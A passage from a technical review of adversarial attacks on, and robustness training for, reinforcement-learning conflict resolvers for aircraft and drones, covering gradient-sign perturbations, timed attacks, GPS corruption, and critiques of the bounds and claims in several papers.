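Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each weight rose slightly. With the weights fixed, the same calculation gives the effect of a slight rise in each input, such as an intruder's reported distance. An attacker then moves every input in the direction that makes the network's preferred action less probable.

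The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

$$\mathbf{x}_{adv} = \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u}; \theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, $\mathbf{u}$ the available actions and $\theta$ the weights. The loss $J$ is small when the network gives its preferred action a high probability, so raising $J$ lowers that probability. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each input, and the bound $\varepsilon$ sets how far each input moves.

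Suppose a policy decides whether to turn from two inputs, the intruder's distance $d$ and its closing speed $v$, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It turns when the margin $m = 2v - 3d + 0.1$ is positive. With $d$ = 0.30 and $v$ = 0.45, the margin is 0.10, so the aircraft turns. If the logistic function converts the margin into a probability, the gradient of the loss is 1.43 for distance and −0.95 for speed. The attacker therefore raises the distance and lowers the speed. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.03, four combinations of signs are possible, and only the one that follows the gradient changes the decision:

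| Change in distance | Change in closing speed | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.05 | Hold course |
| +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.07 | Turn |
| −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.13 | Turn |
| −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.25 | Turn |

If the scales run to 10 km and 100 m/s, the harmful change is 300 metres and 3 m/s.

The more inputs there are, the less likely random noise is to match the harmful combination of signs. Twenty inputs have over a million such combinations. If all 20 affect the margin equally, the attack shifts it by 20 times the effect of one input, whereas random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 4.5 (the square root of 20) times that effect.

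The method is exact in this example because the margin is a linear function of the inputs. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the inputs change, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and moving the inputs back within the bound if they have left it.

### One free-flying aircraft among fixed routes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, tested adversarial attacks on a conflict resolver, in what they describe as the first work on the adversarial vulnerability of learned air traffic controllers. Their two-dimensional simulator contains 3 to 25 fixed routes, each with one aircraft that never changes heading or speed. One free-flying aircraft starts in a corner and has to reach a random target within 1,000 steps. At each step it has nine possible actions, because it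 can speed up, slow down or keep its speed while turning left, turning right or keeping its heading.

Their best agent has two networks that each estimate the future reward of every action. The goal network's reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus 0.0001 per step. The safety network's reward is −1 for a collision (the paper's word for an NMAC) and −0.5 for a loss of separation. The agent discards actions whose safety value is below the average for all nine actions, then takes the remaining action with the highest sum of the two values. In one dangerous situation, the agent accelerated straight ahead, although the goal network favoured accelerating to the left and the safety network favoured a right turn.

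Wang and colleagues compared four agents, with and without the separate safety network, in 500 test episodes with ten routes. Two agents received data on every aircraft and trained with a fixed number of routes. The other two received data on only the three nearest aircraft and trained with a random number of routes.

| Separate safety network | Aircraft in the input | Collision rate | Average steps to target |
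|---|---|---|---|
| No | All | 15.0% | 203 |
| Yes | All | 11.8% | 325 |
| No | Nearest three | 11.8% | 217 |
| Yes | Nearest three | 2.0% | 316 |

Either change alone reduced collisions from 75 to 59, and both together reduced them to 10. The best agent's flights took 56% more steps than the plain agent's, and 1.8% of them ran out of time.

### Attacks on safety and on progress

Because the safety and goal networks are separate, an attacker can target either one. The safety attack uses the safety network's gradient, and the goal attack uses the goal network's. Wang and colleagues first altered the inputs at every step. The safety attack caused more collisions but hardly affected flight time. The goal attack made flights longer and left more of them unfinished, but it also caused more collisions.

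Wang and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to the longer flights, which give the aircraft more time to meet others. Dividing collisions by steps flown would test this. If the rate per step also rose, the goal attack would be making individual decisions more dangerous as well as lengthening flights. This is possible because both networks receive the same altered inputs, and the action depends on the values from both.

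Most of the further tests used a magnitude of 0.03. The random noise in Guo and colleagues' voting module was up to three times as large, yet their policy became safer with it. However, the tasks and networks differ, and the two scales may also differ.

### Choosing when to attack

Many decisions in a flight hardly matter. If no other aircraft is near, a wrong turn delays the flight by a few seconds. The same is true of video games, and Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* to attack game-playing agents less often. In Pong, altering the image makes the agent miss if the ball is about to reach the paddle, but has no effect while the ball is far away. Across five Atari games, attacking only at selected moments reduced the score as much as attacking at every step, while altering a quarter as many images.

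To find these moments, the attacker measures how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst. For an agent that estimates a value $Q(\mathbf{x}, u)$ for each action, Wang and colleagues convert the values into probabilities and take the difference between the largest and the smallest:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \max_u \pi_u - \min_u \pi_u, \qquad \pi_u = \frac{e^{Q(\mathbf{x},u)}}{\sum_k e^{Q(\mathbf{x},k)}}$$

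The attack occurs only when $p$ exceeds a threshold. The safety attack calculates $p$ from the safety network's values. In open airspace, all nine values might be zero, which gives every action a probability of 0.11 and makes $p$ zero. If one action is safe and the other eight have a value of −0.5, the probabilities are 0.171 and 0.104, so $p$ is 0.067. With a threshold of 0.05, the attack would occur only in the second situation.

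At magnitude 0.03, the timed attack caused as many collisions as the constant attack while altering about 25% of the steps. Altering 10% was enough to match the constant attack's effect on losses of separation, flight time and unfinished flights. Random timing was much less efficient. For example, the randomly timed goal attack had to alter more than half of the steps before flight times rose significantly.

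A test that adds perturbations at random moments can therefore make a policy look safer than it is. Designers could also use the preference measure to find the minority of steps where an independent check of the inputs would be most useful.

### Was the better agent more vulnerable?

When Wang and colleagues ran the timed attack on all four agents, only the best agent became significantly worse as the attack altered more steps. They conclude that more powerful models are more vulnerable.

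But the attack was not equally strong against all four agents. It uses the agent's own value estimates to choose when to change the inputs and in which direction. If those estimates are inaccurate, it changes the inputs at unimportant moments and in directions that don't help the attack. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for its weak effect on the other agent with a safety network. The two agents without a safety network had no separate safety values to attack. The experiment therefore shows only that accurate value estimates help this particular attack, not that better agents are easier to mislead.

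An experiment on simulated robots shows how large the difference can be. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked one trained two-legged walker in several ways, with the same bound on the perturbations each time. One attack used the value network left over from training. For another, they trained a new value network on the finished policy and penalised erratic changes in its output when the action changed slightly, so that its gradient would guide the attack reliably.

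| Change to the walker's inputs | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 4,620 |
| Attack guided by the value network from training | 4,589 |
| Random noise | 4,480 |
| Attack guided by the new value network | 914 |

A tester who used only the first attack would have concluded that this policy was almost immune. The three agents that resisted Wang and colleagues' attack may likewise be vulnerable to a different one.

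A fairer comparison would use an attack that doesn't depend on each agent's own values. One of the weaker agents takes the same 20 inputs as the best one, so the best agent's safety network could determine when and in which direction to attack both. The comparison should include the final collision rate as well as the increase, since an agent whose rate rises from 2% to 10% under attack is still safer than one that stays at 15%.

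The claim that better agents are more vulnerable can be true in special cases. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which the best policy receives no reward under attack, while a random policy is unaffected because it ignores its inputs. An aircraft agent cannot avoid traffic by ignoring it, however, and their other results point the opposite way. An ordinary policy for a simulated humanoid robot scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest one. A policy trained for robustness scored 6,624 and 6,074 respectively, so the better agent was also much less vulnerable.

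*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues more generally that the optimal policy is inherently robust to attack. This is plausible for small changes in most traffic. If an intruder will cross well ahead, the best action is the same whether the reported distance is 10 km or 10.1 km. It is less plausible when passing in front of an intruder is almost as good as passing behind it, or the reverse, because a small error can change which action the policy chooses.

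Some of the weakness can also lie in the policy's strategy, however well the network represents it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with an agent that moves on a grid and uses a lookup table instead of a neural network. Shifting the agent's observed position by one cell was enough to send it into a trap repeatedly. An aircraft that aims to pass an intruder at exactly the minimum distance has a similar problem.

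### What the attack assumes

The attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiments has full access to both networks, including their weights and their values at every step. The attack uses the same values that make the agent's decisions explainable. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that such controllers be explainable but that their internal structure be hidden during use.

Hiding an agent's network structure may give limited protection. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose the perturbations, rewarding it whenever the first agent lost reward. This method requires running the agent many times but doesn't need access to its gradients. It was also stronger than earlier attacks. It made some simulated robots move in the wrong direction, whereas the earlier attacks made them stop.

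A second assumption that favours the attacker is that each of the 20 inputs can be altered independently. The inputs include the ownship's speed and heading as well as its velocity along each axis, so changing one without the others gives a physically impossible motion. The changes can also switch between increasing and decreasing an input from one step to the next, which makes an intruder on a steady course appear to jump. A simple consistency check could reject some of these inputs, and a tracking filter would smooth out part of the rest. An attack limited to plausible inputs would have fewer possible changes to choose from and would probably do less damage.

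The surrounding aircraft in the simulator never react. In real traffic, a neighbour might move aside and prevent a collision that the simulator counts, or its manoeuvre might set off further conflicts. Wang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say more realistic simulations are needed.

### Training against attacks

In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that the obvious defence, attacking the agent during training, often fails. When they attacked half of the training steps, the walker did not learn to walk, and its reward without an attack fell from 4,620 to −11.

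They did better with a penalty on how much the action changes when the inputs move within the bound. The reasoning comes from a limit on the damage an attacker can do:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{max}\, D$$

$V$ is the policy's expected total reward without an attack, and $\tilde{V}$ is its expected total reward under the worst attack. $R_{max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $D$ is the largest shift in the action probabilities that a permitted change can cause. Reducing $D$ therefore reduces the possible loss of reward.

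The limit is a weak safety guarantee. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, it multiplies $D$ by about 19,800 times $R_{max}$, but the total reward can never fall by more than 200 times $R_{max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01, meaning that no permitted change shifts the action probabilities by more than one percentage point.

In practice, the penalty helped a lot. The best walker scored 4,912 without an attack and 2,468 under the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty on agents that choose among a few actions by estimated value, as Wang and colleagues' agents do. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21 under attack, while an agent trained with the penalty still scored 21.

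*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites results by Korkmaz showing that certified adversarial training, which aims to make a policy provably resistant to input changes within a set bound, can limit how well the policy generalises. A conflict resolver hardened against small input changes would therefore need new tests in unfamiliar sectors and traffic. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that training can improve performance both with and without attacks, but it also cites attacks that still work against robustly trained agents.

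### Later tests on drones

Recent work on learned aircraft avoidance has moved from demonstrating attacks to comparing defences. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) trained a drone to fly past moving obstacles in three dimensions. They produced four robust policies by letting an adversary control 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the drone's action during training. They then measured how much each policy's value estimates changed under attack. The 30% policy's estimates changed least at most attack strengths, but the 20% policy's changed less at one.

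They therefore added a selector that switches between policies, favouring those that recently did well on this measure. Under a 50-step gradient attack with four obstacles, the selector produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than one robust training method and 10% more than another. The tests ran for 100 episodes, so the smaller difference could easily be chance. The measure also requires clean inputs for comparison, which are available in a simulator but not to a drone under attack.

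Panda and Guo also used large attacks, with strengths of up to 2.5 in an environment where the drone's protective radius is 1.5 units and its target is about 13 units away. If the inputs use the same units, as they appear to, an attack could move an obstacle's apparent position by more than the protective radius. The results therefore show how the policies perform on badly wrong data, and are hard to compare with results from attacks of magnitude 0.03.

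In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) tested whether training against one kind of error helps with another. They trained a policy against gradient attacks of increasing strength, while keeping the errors in its value estimates similar from one stage to the next. They then tested it with a constant error in the drone's own position, which was not part of its training. The drone reached its destination in 99% to 100% of episodes, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the existing robust methods. A policy with no robust training also did better than those methods, but much worse than the new policy.

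This agrees with Li, Mao and colleagues' finding, on other tasks, that robustness to one disturbance often does not carry over to another, but it also shows that suitable training can make it carry over. However, the score records only whether the drone arrived within 500 steps, and Panda and colleagues warn that it does not measure collision avoidance. A drone could arrive on time after flying too close to several obstacles.

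The obstacles in both drone studies follow set paths, like the aircraft in Wang and colleagues' simulator. Newer work includes several learning aircraft, and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) trains them against position errors that affect the ownship and its neighbours together. Zongo and Wei suggest their run-time correction could complement or replace such training. The correction would suit an operator who cannot retrain a policy already in service.

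## Corrupted GPS positions shared by all aircraft

Wang and colleagues' attack altered the inputs of only one aircraft, but bad GPS data can affect a whole group of small drones at once, because each drone broadcasts the position its own receiver calculates. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis, Topcu and Wei trained a policy to keep drones apart when its data on every aircraft may be wrong at the same time. The policy withstood more corruption than an ordinary one, but apparently only in tests with the kind of corruption it had trained on.

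### Errors with a common cause

A drone calculates its distance to an intruder from its own GPS position and the one the intruder broadcasts. If its own position is wrong, its distance to every intruder is wrong, even when the broadcasts it receives are accurate. If the drone is between tall buildings or near a jammer, its neighbours probably are too, so their broadcasts are also wrong. Controllers can check an airliner's position by radar, but drones that rely on Remote ID have no independent check.

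When aircraft have independent faults and one has bad data, the other can usually still try to avoid it, but a shared cause removes this protection too. If two drones each have bad data 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both have bad data at once only 0.01% of the time. If the same interference always affects both, they both have bad data 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

How much harm the errors do depends on their directions. Suppose two drones are 250 metres apart, and each reported position can be wrong by 60 metres along the line between them:

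| Errors | Apparent distance |
|---|---|
| One position wrong | 190 or 310 m |
| Both wrong, in opposite directions | 130 or 370 m |
| Both wrong, in the same direction | 250 m |

Identical errors cancel, as a shared wind does, although both drones then have the wrong distance to the next crossing.

### GPS interference in aviation today

Official figures on interference come mostly from airliners. According to Alnadaf's *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI* (2026), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming prevents a receiver from locking onto satellite signals, while spoofing makes it calculate a false position, possibly without detecting anything wrong.

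The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, tracks GPS losses in shared flight data. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) gives these rates:

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

A presentation at an ICAO workshop, using data from the same programme, gives 59 affected flights per 1,000 for 2025, so the final figure may be slightly higher. Reports of spoofing rose 193% from 2023 to 2025, compared with 67% for jamming, according to IATA (2026). In Europe, reported interference events rose from 3,200 in 2022 to 12,000 in 2024, according to a working paper for the ICAO Assembly.

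Interference is much more common in some regions than it is worldwide. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told ICAO that interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region, and over 40% in some areas, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. One event can also affect many aircraft at once. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming disrupted GPS on dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, 2026).

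*Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the FAA does not monitor for interference in real time and can investigate only after someone reports it. Spoofing around Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures, and pilots had to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead.

Small drones often lack such a fallback. However, the airline figures count events or affected flights rather than the share of time when positions are wrong, so they do not show how often a drone's policy would receive false data.

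### A bounded worst case

Zongo and colleagues simulated two routes in BlueSky, each about 10 km long, that cross once and later merge. Drones with the performance of Amazon's MK30 enter each route at random intervals of at least 30 seconds and cruise at 20 m/s. Every second, the shared policy can raise or lower a drone's speed by 2.57 m/s (5 knots) or leave it unchanged, within a range of 7.5 to 36 m/s.

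The policy receives six numbers for the ownship and six for each of up to five intruders within 500 metres. Four of the six describe motion: two position coordinates, heading and speed. The others are the distance to the destination and the previous action. If $S$ is the true table of numbers and $\tilde{S}$ the one that reaches the policy, then

$$\tilde{S} = \begin{cases} S & \text{with probability } 1-R \\ \Xi & \text{with probability } R \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } |\Xi - S| \le \kappa$$

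$\Xi$ is the worst table that an adversary can produce without changing any entry by more than its limit in $\kappa$. The limits are 60 metres for each position coordinate, 2 m/s for speed and 5 degrees for heading. The position limit comes from measured GPS errors among tall buildings, which range from 10 to 60 metres. Over 30 seconds, a speed error of 2 m/s also shifts an aircraft's projected position by 60 metres, and a heading error of 5 degrees at 20 m/s shifts it sideways by 52 metres.

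The simulator calculates the reward from the true positions. For each intruder, the penalty rises from zero at 500 metres to 0.08 at just over 100 metres, then jumps by 1 at 100 metres, which is the NMAC distance. Each speed change also adds a small penalty.

The model is harsher than reality in one respect. The adversary calculates its errors separately for each drone's observation, so a neighbour can appear too far east in one drone's data and too far west in another's. In reality, a false broadcast gives every receiver the same position.

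### Finding the worst observation

With 36 numbers, each of which could sit at its upper or lower limit, there are about 69 billion combinations to try. Zongo and colleagues avoid the search by using the gradient of the value function $V$, which estimates future reward. For small changes $\delta_i$ in the inputs,

$$V(S + \delta) \approx V(S) + \sum_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\,\delta_i$$

Each input contributes a separate term to the sum, so the adversary can minimise the terms one at a time. If raising an input would raise the value, the adversary lowers it as far as its limit allows, and if raising it would lower the value, the adversary raises it to its limit. In one formula,

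$$\Xi^\star = S - \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla V(S)), \qquad V(\Xi^\star) \approx V(S) - \sum_i \kappa_i \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_i}\right|$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is the fast gradient sign method with a separate limit for each input, aimed at the value estimate instead of the preferred action.

Suppose, for illustration, that the estimated value rises by 0.002 for each metre of distance to an intruder and falls by 0.03 for each m/s of closing speed. If the adversary can change the distance by up to 60 metres and the closing speed by up to 2 m/s, it makes the intruder appear 60 metres closer and closing 2 m/s faster. The estimated value then falls by 60 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.18.

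Zongo and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\kappa\|^2$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes. Halving the limits in $\kappa$ therefore cuts the possible error to a quarter. But the immediate penalty jumps at 100 metres. Moving an intruder 60 metres closer, from 130 metres to 70, raises the penalty from 0.074 to 1.086, while the slope at 130 metres predicts an increase of only 0.012. The value function averages over possible futures, which smooths out some of this jump but probably not all of it.

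The proof also assumes a smoothly changing gradient, which the paper acknowledges its own network does not have. The paper treats the network as flat pieces joined at edges where the gradient changes abruptly. The formula is exact if all the permitted observations lie on one piece. Otherwise, the possible error grows in proportion to the limits on the adversary's changes, rather than to their square. The adversary may still move each input in the right direction, because a shorter distance between aircraft is usually worse on both sides of an edge.

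### Looking dangerous and being dangerous

A more serious limitation is that the adversary picks the observation that the value network rates worst, which need not be the one that leads to the worst action. In this invented example, a drone is approaching a crossing just behind an intruder and ought to slow down:

| False observation | Estimated value | Resulting action | True expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
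| Intruder appears closer | −0.90 | Slow down | 0.10 |
| Intruder appears farther away | −0.05 | Hold speed | 0.80 |

The adversary chooses the first row because its estimated value is lower, and the drone slows down as it should. The second row is much more dangerous, but the adversary rejects it because it looks safe. To find it, an adversary would have to minimise the true value of the resulting actions,

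$$\sum_u \pi(u \mid \Xi)\, Q(S, u)$$

where $Q(S,u)$ is the expected future reward of action $u$ in the true situation.

The adversary in training therefore probably produces mostly false alarms, which can still cause NMACs. Drones on the same route enter at least 600 metres apart at cruising speed, outside each other's 500-metre range, but one that repeatedly slows down for nonexistent conflicts will let the drone behind catch up. Training with false alarms may not prepare a policy for errors that hide a real conflict. Zongo and Wei tested their run-time correction against such errors, so the two methods are hard to compare.

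### Training with two penalties

Zongo and colleagues first trained a nominal policy and its value network on clean data and froze both. They then trained the robust policy on corrupted data, with the corruption probability drawn each time from 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. The adversary always used the gradient of the frozen value network. If it had used the network still in training, its attacks would have changed whenever the policy did.

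Two penalties supplement the usual PPO objective. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $q$ is from another set $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_u p(u) \ln \frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the probabilities of holding speed, slowing down and speeding up are 80%, 10% and 10% with clean data, and corruption changes them to 75%, 15% and 10%, the divergence is 0.011.

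The invariance penalty, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used, compares the robust policy's action probabilities on clean and corrupted versions of the same situation. The anchoring penalty compares the robust policy with the frozen nominal policy on clean data, which discourages the robust policy from losing skills the nominal policy has. Each penalty has a weight of 0.01.

Zongo and colleagues trained two more versions, each without one of the penalties. The version without anchoring had many NMACs even when the data were clean. They conclude that training for consistent output without a stable reference destroys what the network has learned about traffic. The invariance penalty permits this because a policy that ignores its inputs responds identically to clean and corrupted data, and so incurs no penalty.

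Without the invariance penalty, the policy did well at low corruption but deteriorated sharply above a corruption probability of about 0.5, the highest level in training. The invariance penalty may therefore matter most beyond the training range, and much of the benefit at lower levels could come from training on corrupted data. Training a version with neither penalty would test this.

### Results over 100 episodes

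On clean data, the nominal and robust policies were about equally safe. With the nominal policy, NMACs stayed near zero up to a corruption probability of about 0.25, then rose steeply to about 18 per episode at 0.95. With the robust policy, they stayed near zero up to about 0.35 and reached about 5 per episode at 0.95. The robust policy also kept drones farther apart on average at every level of corruption.

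At 0.95, the nominal policy's performance drops by about 18 NMACs per episode, and it has about 13 more NMACs per episode than the robust policy. Most of the drop thus comes from unfamiliarity with corrupted data, while about 5 NMACs remain even for a policy trained on such data. This understates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the robust policy never trained above 0.5, and a policy trained at 0.95 might do better still.

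"Near zero" is also imprecise on a scale that reaches 18. Zongo and Wei's run-time correction cut NMACs twelvefold, but the rates before and after the correction would both look close to zero on this scale.

A policy with no robust training coped when a quarter of its observations were as wrong as the adversary could make them, probably because corruption in the model is independent from one second to the next. One wrong speed change shifts a drone's position by less than 3 metres after a second, and the next clean observation lets the policy reverse the change. Several bad observations in a row do more damage. The chance that any given three consecutive observations are all corrupted is 1.6% at a corruption probability of 0.25, 4.3% at 0.35 and 86% at 0.95.

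Real interference usually persists, whereas the errors tested here are scattered among good data. A drone takes about 500 seconds to fly one of these routes at cruising speed, so at a corruption probability of 0.35 it receives bad data for around 175 seconds. If those seconds were consecutive, the drone would fly 3.5 km without an accurate observation. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as errors become more persistent. They also leave out late and missing broadcasts, so the results do not cover jamming that removes positions altogether.

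### How much the bound guarantees

The theoretical part of the work sets an upper limit on how much reward the policy can lose when its data is corrupted. Let $B$ be the average divergence between the policy's action probabilities on clean and corrupted data, which the invariance penalty reduces. Let $Q_{max}$ be the largest possible absolute value of the expected future reward.

The argument has three steps. First, a single decision made on corrupted data changes the expected reward by at most $2Q_{max}$ times the total variation distance, which is the total probability that moves from some actions to others. Second, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{B/2}$ on average, so one corrupted decision costs at most $Q_{max}\sqrt{2B}$. Third, each future decision is corrupted with probability $R$, and its cost is discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step.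 Adding up all the future steps gives

$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\, Q_{max} \sqrt{2B}$$

Zongo and colleagues used $\gamma$ = 0.99. With $R$ = 0.35, the fraction is 34.65, which gives these limits:

| Average divergence $B$ | Average shift in action probabilities, at most | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 percentage points | 4.9 × $Q_{max}$ |
| 0.0017 | 2.9 percentage points | 2.0 × $Q_{max}$ |
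| 0.0004 | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 × $Q_{max}$ |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 percentage points | 0.5 × $Q_{max}$ |

Future reward always lies between $-Q_{max}$ and $Q_{max}$, so no policy can lose more than $2Q_{max}$. The first row is therefore uninformative, and the formula improves on this limit only when $B$ is below about 0.0017. In this simulator, rewards are never positive, so the loss cannot exceed $Q_{max}$ and $B$ has to be below about 0.0004. Zongo and colleagues do not report the value of $B$ that their policy achieved.

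Even a limit of half of $Q_{max}$ would be of little use to an operator, because it would permit a great many NMACs. The reward rules allow a penalty of up to about 5.5 per second, if five intruders are all at zero distance, and the discounted total of such penalties is about 550. Half of that is 275, whereas an NMAC with one intruder incurs a penalty of about 1.1 per second.

A small change to the first step would give a much tighter limit. The loss from a changed decision depends on the difference in value between the best and worst available actions, not on the total reward at stake, and that difference is seldom large for one second of acceleration. If it were never more than 1% of $Q_{max}$, the limit for $B$ = 0.01 would fall from 4.9 times $Q_{max}$ to about 0.025 times. Someone would still have to show that the 1% figure holds for the trained network, including in the tightest encounters.

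$B$ is also an average, so it can be small even if the divergence is large in a few situations. An average of 0.01 could mean a divergence of zero in 99% of situations and 1 in the rest. A divergence of about 1 is enough for the probability of the right action to fall from 90% to 25%. If those situations are the close encounters, the policy fails where failure is most dangerous. Corruption may also lead drones into situations that were rare when $B$ was measured.

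The paper also misapplies the formula. It presents the formula as a limit on the gap between the ordinary value and the "robust value", which the adversary lowers by choosing the observation that looks worst. If a policy ignores its inputs, its $B$ is zero, so the formula gives a gap of zero. But a drone with traffic close ahead has a lower expected reward than one in empty airspace, whatever its policy, so the adversary can still find an observation with a lower value and the gap is not zero. The three steps above instead support a limit on the loss from decisions made on corrupted data, which is the more useful quantity.

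### The same adversary in training and testing

Zongo and colleagues describe only one method of generating corrupted observations and one pair of routes. The tests therefore appear to have used the same adversary and routes as training. At corruption probabilities up to 0.5, the robust policy was tested under its training conditions, and only the higher probabilities were new.

The adversary may also have been better suited to the nominal policy, because it used the gradient of the value network trained with that policy. The robust policy has its own value network, which may be most sensitive in other directions. Zhang and colleagues' walking robot resisted an attack guided by an unsuitable value network, and the robust policy could likewise have a weakness that this adversary misses.

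A stronger test would keep both trained policies and change the attack. It could recalculate the gradient from the robust policy's own value network, or minimise the true value of the resulting actions. Both are possible because the simulator has the true positions. The test could also keep the same error on each drone for a minute at a time, or use other routes.

The comparison also doesn't include a policy trained for robustness by a more ordinary method. As Zongo and colleagues say, their baseline is a nominal policy, so the results show that training with an adversary helps, but not that this adversary works better than a slower iterative one or random noise. Random noise would be the most informative alternative to add, and it takes the least computation. Training with random noise made little difference in Vlaskin and colleagues' drone experiments, but the test errors there were also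 random.

### Switching between robust policies

Operators do not know in advance how strong interference will be, and the best policy may differ between mild and severe corruption. Panda and Guo's selector therefore switches during flight between their four robust policies and a standard one.

The selector uses discounted Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between options whose quality is uncertain and may change. It keeps a count of successes and failures for each policy. At each step it draws a random success rate for each policy from the range its counts make plausible, then uses the policy with the highest draw. A policy with few results has a wide range, so the selector still tries it occasionally.

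The policy whose value estimates shift least under attack is the most likely to score a success, and one with twice that shift is half as likely. The selector multiplies its old counts by 0.8 at every step, so a result from ten steps ago has 11% of its original weight. This lets the selector change its choice when the attack becomes stronger.

Panda and Guo's tests went further beyond training than Zongo and colleagues' did. The policies trained with one moving obstacle but faced four in the tests, and the main test attack used a different algorithm from the one that had guided the selector. The two attacks are related, however, because both follow a network's gradient. The selector had only marginally fewer conflicts than a policy with ordinary adversarial training, whose number of conflicts varied less between episodes. The selector had a clearer advantage in reward, which also depends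 on path length.

Panda and Guo also ran a spoofing test, in which the drone's own position was wrong by 0.04 to 0.06 units at every step. This error is persistent, unlike Zongo and colleagues' corruption, and no policy had trained on it. But it is only about 3% of the drone's protective radius, while Zongo and colleagues allowed an error of 60% of the NMAC distance in each coordinate. On Zongo and colleagues' scale, this error would be about 3 metres, less than the errors that tall buildings routinely cause. The selector earned more reward than the other methods in this test, but Panda and Guo report no conflict counts for it, so the result is better evidence about route efficiency than about separation.

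They call the system "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, and offer a proof that its expected reward keeps rising. The conclusion as stated cannot be right, because it requires the rate of improvement to stay above zero indefinitely, which would make the reward grow without limit. The selector only chooses among fixed policies, so it can do no better than the best of them for each situation. It can learn which policy suits the current attack, but it stops improving once it has.

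In real flight, the selector has no clean data for comparison, so a warning from the receiver could replace its measure. According to Alnadaf, ICAO plans onboard interference detection in 2027–2029 and satellite signal authentication from 2030. Such a warning would be of little use for deciding when to switch to Zongo and colleagues' robust policy, because that policy was already about as safe as the nominal one on clean data. It would be more useful for deciding when to stop new departures or increase the spacing between drones, since wider spacing leaves more room for position errors whichever policy is in use.

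## Collisions found in the ACAS Xu neural networks under ideal conditions

Neural networks that researchers trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, steered simulated aircraft into near mid-air collisions (NMACs) even when the data were exact, the aircraft followed the networks' advice instantly and the intruder flew straight. The speeds and distances were within the range they were designed to handle. In most of the earlier cases, by contrast, a policy did worse when the traffic, the data or other aircraft's behaviour differed from its training, or when someone had altered its inputs.

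### A table and its compressed copy

ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family and acts in roughly the last minute before a possible collision, later than a conflict resolver. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft, including random accelerations by the intruder. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the collision, to produce a large table with a score for every advisory in every situation. For horizontal manoeuvres, seven numbers describe the situation: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

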